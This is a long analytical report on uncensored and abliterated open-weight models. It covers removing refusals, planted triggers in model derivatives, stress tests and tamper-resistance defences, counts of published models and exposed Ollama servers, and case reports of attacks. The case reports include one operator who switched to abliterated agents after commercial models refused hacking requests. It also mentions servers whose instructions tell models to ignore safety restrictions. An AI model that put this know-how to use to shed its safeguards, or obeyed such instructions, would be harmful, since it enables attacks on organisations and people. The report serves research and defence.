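Comparing digital fingerprints, like those David and Gervais recorded, can reveal that somebody swapped or altered a model file after its release. But the fingerprint will still match if the original publisher added the hidden behaviour.

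An operator can also compare a derivative's weights with the stock model's. But weight edits that remove refusals also create differences, so a difference by itself proves nothing. Retraining can change weights throughout the model. The comparison may show where the weights changed, but it won't readily show how those changes affect the model's behavior.

The template needs checking as well as the weights. The faulty template that Fafuła found was apparently an accident, but someone could deliberately use a template to insert or remove instructions without touching the weights. Operators can reduce this risk by using the stock model's template. Quantised copies often come from yet another publisher, whom the operator would also have to trust.

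Running the derivative and its parent through the same tasks and planted instructions is still worthwhile because it can reveal careless damage and crude tampering. The operator has to rely on controls outside the model to limit the harm from a trigger that the tests miss. For example, an agent without permission to change payment details can't change them, even if the publisher planted a trigger to make it try. For someone whose only complaint is over-refusal, a stock model that refuses less may be the simpler choice, because it doesn't require trusting an unknown publisher.

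## Stress tests by developers, and attempts to make safeguards last

Developers can't recall an open-weight model after release, so they need to know beforehand what it could do without its refusals and whether anything would make its safeguards harder to remove.

### Testing a modified model

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, after its researchers had tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harms from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would change the model first.

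One of their biology tests asks open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about zero because it always refused. After the researchers trained it to comply and improved its biology skills, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what a skilled and well-funded group could achieve. They assumed the group had good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They tested biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level.

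They removed the refusals without difficulty. The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it further in each of the two risk areas and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

OpenAI's internal rules define a "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek with a web browser. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin.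 It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

In cybersecurity, removing refusals made no difference, because the original model had not refused any of the tests. Extra training raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles slightly, within the margin of error, but the score remained below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network tests, which required an agent to carry out a series of steps, without hints.

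Most of the failures came from managing time badly, making malformed tool calls and giving up on promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with hacking. The uncensored gpt-oss-120b in the hackathon experiment was usually willing to call harmful tools, but Wallace and colleagues' results suggest that such an agent would often have failed to finish a difficult attack.

An attacker can also have the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That might be feasible for someone using a private machine to search public code for flaws. It would probably be too conspicuous for an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's live system.

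### How the results affected the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that before release the company asked whether an attacker could retrain the model to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and answered no to the first question. On the second, the company found that on most of the biology tests another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to release.

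OpenAI's researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. This makes OpenAI's answer to the second question more convincing. But the researchers acknowledge a weakness in comparing each release with what is already available. Each model could be only slightly more dangerous than the last and the series could still reach a dangerous level, so the absolute level of capability matters too.

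The tests may also have underestimated the model's abilities. The training sets were fairly small, and the harness gave the agent only basic tools. Wallace and colleagues cite evidence that a better harness, such as one that divides a job among several agents, improves hacking performance. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it published its method and brought in SecureBio.

The results are more than a year old and apply to one model. Anyone assessing a 2026 release should check its documentation for the same kind of test, preferably one that used a current harness and involved outsiders.

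### The safety gap and model size

The safety gap mentioned earlier comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. To calculate it, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, multiply two figures:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests that it agrees to answer. The gap is how much accuracy multiplied by compliance increases once the safeguards are removed.

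Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model answers 80% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests, giving it a score of 4%. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95%, the score rises to 76%, a gap of 72 percentage points. A small model with the same compliance rates but only 40% accuracy goes from 2% to 38%, a gap of 36 points. The small model's refusals were just as easy to remove, but its gap is smaller because it answers fewer questions correctly.

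Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The larger models answered more of the questions correctly, so a developer that releases a model in several sizes can't rely on a test of the smallest one.

The measure is fairly crude. The accuracy questions are multiple choice with four options, so a fully compliant model that knew nothing would still score about 25%. Choosing the right option is much easier than writing a usable answer. The researchers used small question sets and only two ways of removing safeguards, and other methods might reveal more. They tested models in chat, so the gap for an agent could be larger or smaller depending on how well it uses tools.

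### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data stripped of biology documents that could help someone develop a weapon.

A program searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, it deleted every matching document, between 8% and 9% of the total. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and restored the ones it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

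The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (updates to the weights) on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant as the finished models to which the researchers had added safeguards for comparison. The researchers observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

A developer about to train a new model can therefore filter its training data with little downside. But filtering can't protect a model that already exists, and someone must decide beforehand which knowledge to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training well before their models could compete with the best ones of that size, and they didn't train them to act as chatbots or agents. Their results therefore don't show how much capability, if any, a leading agent would lose through filtering.

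Their resistance also has limits. The attackers used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model, so a well-funded group could use far more. More importantly for agents, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was included in their input. An agent with a search tool may be able to find what its training left out.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. It helped when a prompt supplied the missing information, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The experiments do not fully support the claim by Stephen Casper, one of the study's lead researchers, in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous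 capabilities, even after further training attempts".

Reducing the amount of dangerous material in training data may not be enough to keep a model from learning it. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous content and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but not the same reduction in biology data, and found no clear difference in biology performance. A model can probably still learn a fact that appears in half as many documents, which would explain the result.

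### Why filtering suits biology better than coding

Hazardous biology is a good candidate for filtering because it is rare and has its own vocabulary. Few users need an assistant that knows how to make a virus spread more easily. Even so, the keyword search was imprecise, and in the last stage of training the classifier restored nearly half the documents the search had flagged.

Most of the harmful agent tasks in the earlier experiments needed no rare knowledge. The agent that bribed a scripted senator used the same skills as one that pays a supplier. A developer could remove every example of bribery from the training data, and the model could still send money. Removing the examples of sending money too would make the model useless for accounts work.

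Security work has the same problem, since defenders and attackers look for the same defects in the same code. Filtering looks even less promising here because Wallace and colleagues' agent failed mainly through poor planning and clumsy use of tools. Better general training would probably have made it better at hacking too, and developers are trying hard to improve those general skills because customers want them.

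Filtering training data could remove some specialised material, such as collections of working attack code. But a model that programs well might reconstruct part of it, and an agent could download the rest. Filtering is therefore more useful against a few potentially catastrophic uses than against fraud, harassment and everyday hacking.

### Training that resists tampering

A developer can also leave a model's abilities intact and try to make its refusals harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced an influential method called TAR, in which the developer simulates attacks on the model during training and adjusts it so that the safeguards survive them. The researchers reported that TAR was the first method to withstand the attacks they tried.

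Later tests were much less encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters under nine kinds of tampering. Some simulated a malicious attacker, and others a user who retrains a model on harmless data. For each model and kind of tampering, software searched for the settings that made the model most harmful without reducing its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. A separate scorer rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

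Every model had at least one version that scored above 0.74. The models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The 21 models included five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, and only TAR reduced the worst score much, by 0.12. TAR also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Part of the drop came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

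Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Four of the defences changed the average result of malicious attacks by at most 0.04 from the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Two others cut the Llama models' general scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet attackers could still make these models fairly harmful.

The defences did better against a weak attack, which used short retraining on mostly harmless data. On Qwen3 8B, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 on all three models with either of the two defences that the researchers had carefully tuned.

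This kind of protection might help an honest firm that accidentally weakens a model's refusals by retraining it on the firm's own documents. In the main comparison, the ordinary Llama 3 8B scored an average of 0.35 after retraining on harmless data. A version with another defence, CRL, scored 0.26, although malicious attacks worked equally well on both.

Hossain and colleagues ran only preliminary tests on larger models, in which Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones. They did not test data filtering, so their results don't contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues.

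They also did not test the models as agents. Requiring a tampered model to keep its MMLU-Pro score is sensible, because some attacks raised models' harmfulness scores while destroying their abilities. Without this requirement, one attack cut Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. But David and Gervais's Llama derivative lost almost all its ability to use tools, and tests of general knowledge easily miss that kind of damage. Some of the tampered models may therefore be less useful to a malicious agent operator than their scores suggest.

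### Two defences against abliteration

Two proposals from 2026 aim more narrowly to prevent abliteration, which depends on finding a signal inside the model that distinguishes requests it refuses from requests it accepts. Both try to make that signal harder to find while keeping the refusals.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal signal with random stand-ins and, without retraining, adjusts later parts of the model so that the stand-ins trigger refusal. On Llama 3 8B, abliteration lowered the refusal score (higher means more refusal) by 4.3 points without the defence and 2.4 points with it. On Gemma 2 9B, the drop was 23.1 points without the defence and 8.5 with it.

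The defence reduced the models' usefulness by different amounts. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell by 1.4 percentage points, while Gemma's fell from 56% to 34%. Truong tested only one kind of attack and acknowledges that more sophisticated searches might find the hidden signal. He also warns that a developer has to apply the defence before the first release, because an attacker can use any unprotected copy that is already public.

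*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that makes harmful and harmless requests look alike in the signal that an attacker would search for. The training also rewards the model for refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones as before. The researchers, who work at JPMorgan Chase, compared the method with six others on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four attacks that edit weights and one that supplies the opening words of a compliant answer.

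A model that produces gibberish is harmless in a way that nobody wants, so they combined several measurements:

composite = (1 − harm) × worst quality measure × share of knowledge retained

The worst quality measure is the lowest of three figures: the share of answers that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. The table gives average results for one model, Qwen2.5 7B.

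| Version | Harm under attack | Coherent answers | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.50 | 99% | 5% | 78% | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 100% | 6% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Refusal Aliases | 0.06 | 54% | 33% | 66% | 0.42 |

Refusal Aliases had the lowest harm score here largely because the model had stopped answering properly. When asked to help make a replica document as a prank, one protected model produced little more than repeated document numbers. Brugere and colleagues report results for the method on seven models. Its average composite score was 0.38, compared with 0.45 for the same models with no defence. It helped three of them and made four worse.

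Brugere and colleagues have an interest in their method doing well, and they used Truong's default settings instead of tuning them for each model. The results for Refusal Aliases on Qwen also varied widely between training runs. Even so, Truong's own figures for Gemma were a sign that the method could badly damage a model.

INSEP had the highest average composite score on all eight models, with a mean of 0.80 compared with 0.47 for no defence. That is a large improvement with little apparent downside, though the researchers did not test tool use. An attacker could still retrain the model, which worked on every model in TamperBench. The researchers did not test INSEP against retraining, or against an attacker who studies the protected model and adapts the search to it. They describe INSEP as making attacks take more effort, which seems fair until others have tried to break it.

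A defence that forces people to retrain a model instead of editing its weights directly might reduce the number of uncensored versions made by casual users. It would do little to stop a skilled group, and once anyone publishes a working uncensored version, others can use it without retraining the model themselves.

### Putting refusals back

The same internal signal can also be used to restore refusals. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) strengthened it in four uncensored models from the Dolphin family. These models rarely refused by default, so to find the signal, the researchers first instructed them to reject harmful requests. They then edited the weights, removed the instructions, and tested the models on 550 harmful requests and a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

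| Dolphin 3.0 model | Safe responses: before | Safe responses: after | Successful jailbreaks: before | Successful jailbreaks: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 98.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 96.7% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 87.5% | 63.2% |

The edited models still answered at least 99% of harmless requests, and their scores on general tests barely changed. Three of the four had already given safe responses to at least half the harmful requests before the edit, so "uncensored" described them only loosely.

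The 8B model gave a safe response to every plain harmful request, but more than four in five jailbreaks still worked. Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend using their method alongside guard models and other defences.

Editing an uncensored model to restore refusals could help a firm that has built a product on the model and later wants to offer that product to the public. The firm wouldn't have to retrain the model or switch to another. A malicious operator has no reason to make the edit, and can keep using the original Dolphin model even if someone else edits a copy.

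The experiment also tested only chat, and the stock Llama 3.1 8B lost most of its refusals when Rodríguez and colleagues told it to act with tools. A firm that restores refusals for an agent should therefore retest them with its own tools before relaxing any outer controls.

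## Measurements of supply and use

Several research teams have counted thousands of published uncensored models, but nobody appears to have counted how many of them run inside agents. The available clues are downloads, published software, commercial services and scans of servers left open to the internet.

### How many models there are

In October 2024, Lermen and colleagues found 771 models on Hugging Face with the suffix "abliterated". WXXI News reported that the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. The 2024 figures may differ because of the month or the search terms, but by either count the number grew roughly eight to ten times in about two years.

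Three larger counts also include uncensored models made by methods other than abliteration. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* by Sokhansanj (2025), a peer-reviewed article, searched for terms such as "uncensored" in the names, tags and descriptions of repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. It also searched for "roleplay", although a role-play model may still refuse harmful requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* started with models already known to be uncensored and trained software to identify others by their parent models and training data. 10a Labs searched by keyword and had GPT-5 sort the results.

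| Source | Data up to | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | October 2024 | Models with the suffix "abliterated" | 771 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | 2025 | Repositories matching a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories connected with removing safeguards | 12,360 |
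| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |

The larger totals consist mostly of copies. Of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held compressed versions of them, which need less memory. The rest held blends of several models (547) and harmful datasets (178). Compressed versions also made up about three quarters of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. The figure of about 3,500 is therefore the better estimate of how many different uncensored models exist, while the larger totals are more useful for judging how hard it would be to take them all down.

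None of these counts is exact. GPT-5 rejected 30% of the search results as irrelevant, and 10a Labs did not have people check the model's decisions, so the error rate is unknown. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* did test 84 of the models it had identified, and judged all of them to be uncensored.

Uncensored models also make up less than 1% of the models on Hugging Face, even by the count of 12,360. The site held about two million models when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed it.

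Production has sped up, however. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original uncensored models a month until late 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work. Over the next four and a half months, the rate rose to about 338 a month, and the number of publishers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. Most publishers released only one model.

### Why downloads are not users

Download figures for uncensored models can be misleading. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports over 19 million downloads for one uncensored model, Mistral 7B, which is a general-purpose model that its developer released without moderation. It fits the study's broad definition of "uncensored", but people download it for many reasons unrelated to missing refusals.

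The models in that study were downloaded about 179 million times in total, an average of 15,461 each. Seven general-purpose models from the Mistral 7B, GPT-Neo and GPT-J families account for around 40% of those downloads. Downloads are even more concentrated across Hugging Face as a whole, where 249 of 714,018 models received 80% of the total, according to *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025). A typical upload may therefore have hardly any users.

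Even for a single model, download counts don't measure how many people use it. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and that each new rented cloud machine may download the model again. If a small firm tested its software 50 times a day and each test downloaded the model again, that firm alone would add 1,500 downloads in a 30-day month.

The figures can also be too low. A hosting company might download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and people can pass files to one another without using Hugging Face. Some repositories hide their download counts or don't track them.

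Download trends are also difficult to measure. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, found large, unexplained swings in the historical data. It therefore obtained past monthly figures for the largest developers directly from Hugging Face, and its researchers have recorded the totals themselves every day since July 2025. Because of these swings, a sudden jump in older download figures for an uncensored model is weak evidence that its use increased.

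### What the published models can do

Most published uncensored models probably refuse much less than unmodified models, but they don't comply with every request. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation and help with crimes. The modified models complied with 80% of requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion.

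In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, uncensored models answered 69% of harmful requests and ordinary models answered 23%. An answer counted as compliant if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases, so a useless answer could count too. The uncensored models complied with 89% of requests about malware but 40% of requests for adult content. Both studies tested chat, where ordinary models tend to refuse more than they do as agents, so the gap between ordinary and uncensored models could be smaller in agents.

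A model that complies with a request may still be unable to carry it out, and many uncensored models are small. In the data from 10a Labs, 41% of the repositories held models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. The uncensored Llama 3.1 8B that David and Gervais tested, which is in this range, completed none of its 150 security runs.

Few of the publishers seem to have intended their models for agents. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* sorted models by the purposes given in their descriptions and tags, allowing more than one purpose per model. About 30% were described or tagged for erotic or similar role-play, 7% for unrestricted coding and 4% for offensive cybersecurity. A role-play model could still run an agent, but its publisher had little reason to check whether it could use tools.

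### Renting an uncensored model

The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than most people own, but a hosting service can run an uncensored model on its own machines and charge for access. Such services were rare until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found that only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models, was uncensored.

Venice.ai, a commercial service, sells access to well-known closed models alongside uncensored ones. 10a Labs reports that Venice commissioned its own uncensored version of a Mistral model from the creator of the Dolphin family. This version reportedly refused 2.2% of requests. Other people then published 73 copies of it on Hugging Face, and 77 projects on GitHub used either the Venice service or this model.

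Abliteration.ai's main selling point is that its models don't refuse requests. Gizmodo describes it as a Palo Alto startup, founded in 2025, that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Its latest model is a modified version of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released the month before.

Abliteration.ai says its service is for offensive cyber operations, testing an organisation's own defences, and testing agents, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. One of its founders argues that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do and should be able to "move as fast as possible". Some security firms find such models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to retrain existing models themselves. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, expects people to use the models for harm.

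Customers can add their own restrictions through an optional moderation layer, but a malicious customer can leave it off. SC Media reports that the company is working on ways to prevent violence but has no robust identity checks yet.

A hosted service could in principle watch for abuse, a control that is lost when an operator runs a model privately. Abliteration.ai has given up much of that advantage by promising on its product page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, not to retain what customers send or receive. The company could still screen requests as they arrive, but if it keeps that promise, it can't review an account's past requests after someone reports an attack. Without identity checks, it may not know who holds the account either.

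According to the same page, the service works with most software that supports OpenAI's models, which probably includes many agent harnesses. It is unclear how many customers use the service with agent harnesses.

Abliteration.ai also has competitors. The *Abliterated Model Router* page from AllModels, a company that forwards requests to other hosts, lists several independent providers of abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both models are recent, so customers without special hardware are no longer limited to the small uncensored models that make up much of the supply on Hugging Face.

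### How far behind the closed models

The best uncensored models can't be much better than the open-weight models they come from. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to WXXI News. The Singapore joint statement puts the gap at several months.

Removing the refusals adds little to this delay. Abliteration.ai offered its version of GLM-5.3 about a month after the original came out. If open-weight models were nine months behind closed ones, for example, an ability that first appeared in a closed model in January could reach the public in an uncensored model by November. This assumes that the modification leaves the ability intact. David and Gervais's results are a good reason to test that separately for tool use.

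The delay matters most in cybersecurity. In May 2026, WXXI News reported that the most advanced closed models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were becoming good at both finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Security researchers said companies using closed models to find and fix their flaws might keep an advantage over attackers using open-weight ones. That advantage depends on how quickly companies install the fixes, because a flaw remains useful to attackers until it is repaired.

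Individual models also vary widely around the average gap. A rented uncensored GLM-5.3 may be less than a year behind the best closed models, while an 8-billion-parameter model running on a laptop is probably much further behind.

### Software built on uncensored models

Published software is better evidence of use than downloads, because somebody had to choose the model and write a program that uses it. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used an uncensored model, recommended one or selected one by default. About 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents.

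The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began before the new tool made uncensored models much easier to produce. 10a Labs links it to Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, which had made some uncensored models very easy to install. Of the projects, 30% used models from the Dolphin family, which Ollama offers in its standard catalogue. If this explanation is right, many more new models on Hugging Face may change actual use less than the upload figures suggest.

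The two teams that examined GitHub disagree about how much of this software is malicious. 10a Labs classified 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, two security professionals reviewed 229 projects by hand and judged that most were benign and 14 were designed for malicious services. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling that the study labels "not safe for work", including one that imitates Hitler.

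The teams searched at different times and in different ways. Cybersecurity tools, of which 10a Labs found 257, can be hard to classify because a program that tests a network for weaknesses might belong to a defender or an attacker. The 25% figure also comes from an automatic classifier that nobody checked against human judgements.

Few of the projects seem to have attracted much attention. Together they had just over 11,600 stars, or about seven per project. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. A tool that a criminal keeps private wouldn't be on GitHub, so these figures would miss it.

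These categories describe what a program is for, not whether it runs an agent. To count agents, someone would have to check how each program uses its model.

No published measurement seems to show how often people use uncensored models in popular harnesses such as OpenClaw. Many harnesses let the operator choose the model, so an uncensored one may well work, but that doesn't show that people use one. A harness's download count doesn't show this either, because most of its users could be running stock or closed models.

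### Scans of exposed servers

Researchers can observe some private servers directly, because their owners have left them open to the internet. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned on 362 days between February 2025 and February 2026 for computers running Ollama. Ollama has no built-in authentication, so anyone who can reach an exposed server can generally use it.

The number of exposed addresses was 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last. Over the whole year, 152,137 different addresses appeared, but about a quarter did so on only one day and half on five days or fewer. The yearly total therefore greatly exaggerates how many servers were open at any one time. An address also isn't necessarily a separate server, since cloud companies reassign addresses.

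Xu and colleagues also recorded which models the servers offered, but they don't report what share was uncensored. None of the ten most common model names is labelled as uncensored, but those ten account for only about a third of the listings, and the researchers saw 26,087 different names. They also grouped models by family, but they would probably have counted an uncensored derivative of a Llama model as an ordinary Llama.

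The most common model was a version of SmolLM2 with only 135 million parameters, which would be a very poor choice for an agent. Many exposed servers may therefore be experiments that their owners set up and forgot.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a separate scan conducted jointly with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. More than 48% advertised support for tool calls. At least 201 had standard "uncensored" instructions for the model to ignore its safety restrictions.

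SentinelLABS considers the combination of tool calling and poor access controls the most severe risk it found, because a server with tools "can execute privileged operations". The scan probably doesn't establish that nearly half of the servers could do this, because a server can advertise tool calling without being connected to a harness to carry out the calls. The 48% is better evidence of how many servers could support an agent than of how many were actually supporting one.

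The count of 201 servers is also an unreliable measure of uncensored models. A stock model can be told to ignore restrictions and may still refuse, while an uncensored model doesn't need the instruction. The researchers call 201 a lower bound because they could see only some of the instructions. A news report republished by LexisNexis says they could read the instructions for roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That comes to about 2% of all the models, though the true share could be higher if people with harmful purposes are more likely to hide their instructions.

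If tool calling was as common among the 201 servers as among the rest, about 97 had both features. This is the closest these scans come to a count of uncensored agents, but it guesses the overlap, counts instructions instead of models, and doesn't show that any of the servers was running an agent.

Not every server that can be reached can be used. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a smaller test from September 2025, in which researchers sent two simple questions to about 10,600 exposed servers. Only about 1,500, or 14%, answered at least one. Criminals can still abuse the servers that do answer by running models at the owner's expense. The Hacker News (2026) calls the abuse of other people's AI servers "LLMjacking".

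### Use that scans cannot see

Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a scan finds a server only if someone has made it reachable from outside. Xu and colleagues could find only servers on Ollama's default port with an ordinary public address. They would have missed any behind a firewall or a login page, and they didn't look for other programs that run models.

The people these scans miss may differ from the people they find. A hobbyist who copies a setup from an online tutorial may expose a server by accident. A criminal who wants to avoid attention has reason to keep the server private, and so does a hospital that runs a model to protect patient records. Scaling up scan results therefore wouldn't give a sound estimate of private use.

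A downloaded model can run without an internet connection, as WXXI News notes, but an agent usually has to contact other systems to send mail or spend money. The companies that run those systems may notice what the agent does, but they can't normally tell from an email or payment which model was behind it, or whether that model would have refused.

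## Case reports of attack and defence

Investigators sometimes learn which model was used in a real attack, usually because the attacker was careless or the model's owner came forward. To judge whether such a case is evidence about uncensored agents, it helps to know whether the model was open-weight, whether it acted through tools, whether anyone had removed its safety tuning, and whether removing it made a difference.

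### A lone operator with abliterated models

*BOSSAI*, a report published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes the closest match. One person in Taiwan used a network of 12 agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, military systems and emergency services. Some agents built and maintained the network, while others looked for weaknesses in the targets and attacked them. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, including the theft of medical and personal data.

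Commercial models helped the operator build the network, but they resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness. Several required proof that the work was legal and refused when the operator gave none. Chinese open-source models also refused, and their replies included lectures on the law.

The operator then turned to abliterated models running on local hardware. Acronis found them less effective than the commercial models and short of computing power. The agents made frequent mistakes and produced more material than one person could check. They also had instructions not to bother the operator, so they made some odd decisions alone, such as skipping a Honduran military base that they treated as out of scope.

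The operator got rid of the refusals but ended up with less capable agents. Abliteration may have had little to do with the loss of capability, since models that fit on one person's hardware are usually much smaller than commercial ones. Only a comparison with stock versions of the same local models would show how much of the loss abliteration caused.

Removing the refusals probably made a difference here, because the operator turned to weaker models only after better ones had refused. It is harder to say how much of the harm came from the weaker models, because Acronis's summary doesn't link the confirmed breaches to particular models. The agents also used open-source software for automated security testing, which may have carried out many of the attack steps.

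### The attack on Taiwan's government

A separate attack in Taiwan received far more attention. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, suspected Chinese hackers used open-source models against the government, with software that corrected its own mistakes. The Israeli security firm Dream discovered the operation. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that the hackers used eight models, compromised 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records.

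SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the incident. The ministry said only that the attack came from overseas, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

The published accounts disagree on some basic facts. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates the attack to July 1–4, but Codekeeper's *Taiwan Hit by AI-Assisted Cyber-Attack Targeting Government Agencies* dates its start to July 20. Codekeeper identifies the open-source components as OpenClaw and Hermes, which it calls agents, not models. The attackers may have used both open-source harnesses and open-weight models, but a headline about "open-source AI" isn't enough to establish that they used both.

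None of these reports mentions anyone removing a model's safety tuning. CPO Magazine treats the attack as proof that developers' guardrails can't be relied on, but that would also be true if stock models had complied. The agents got into the 85 accounts by guessing predictable passwords. Stock models in the earlier experiments carried out many harmful tasks of similar difficulty, so the attackers may not have needed uncensored ones.

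### Forum posts, criminal chatbots and a prototype

The evidence on extremists is much weaker. WXXI News reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a post in a pro-ISIS chat room by someone who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The claim may be a boast, and even if it is true, it describes someone asking an AI questions rather than using an agent to carry out tasks.

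Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre, worries more about the encouragement models give than the information they provide. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plot with bubbly enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further. This is a serious concern about chatbots, but it has little to do with agents' use of tools.

The would-be phone scammer mentioned earlier wanted an AI that would make the calls, which makes this case a little closer to the subject. Another forum member recommended a program that removes a model's refusals. The exchange shows that criminals know about such programs and recommend them to one another, but not that anyone went on to make a call.

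Criminals also use chatbots, such as WormGPT, whose names suggest a purpose-built model. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are abusing LLMs to help them with hacking activities* reports that versions of WormGPT ran on models from Grok and Mistral. Grok is a commercial service, so a product that criminals advertise as unrestricted may be an ordinary hosted model that they have jailbroken.

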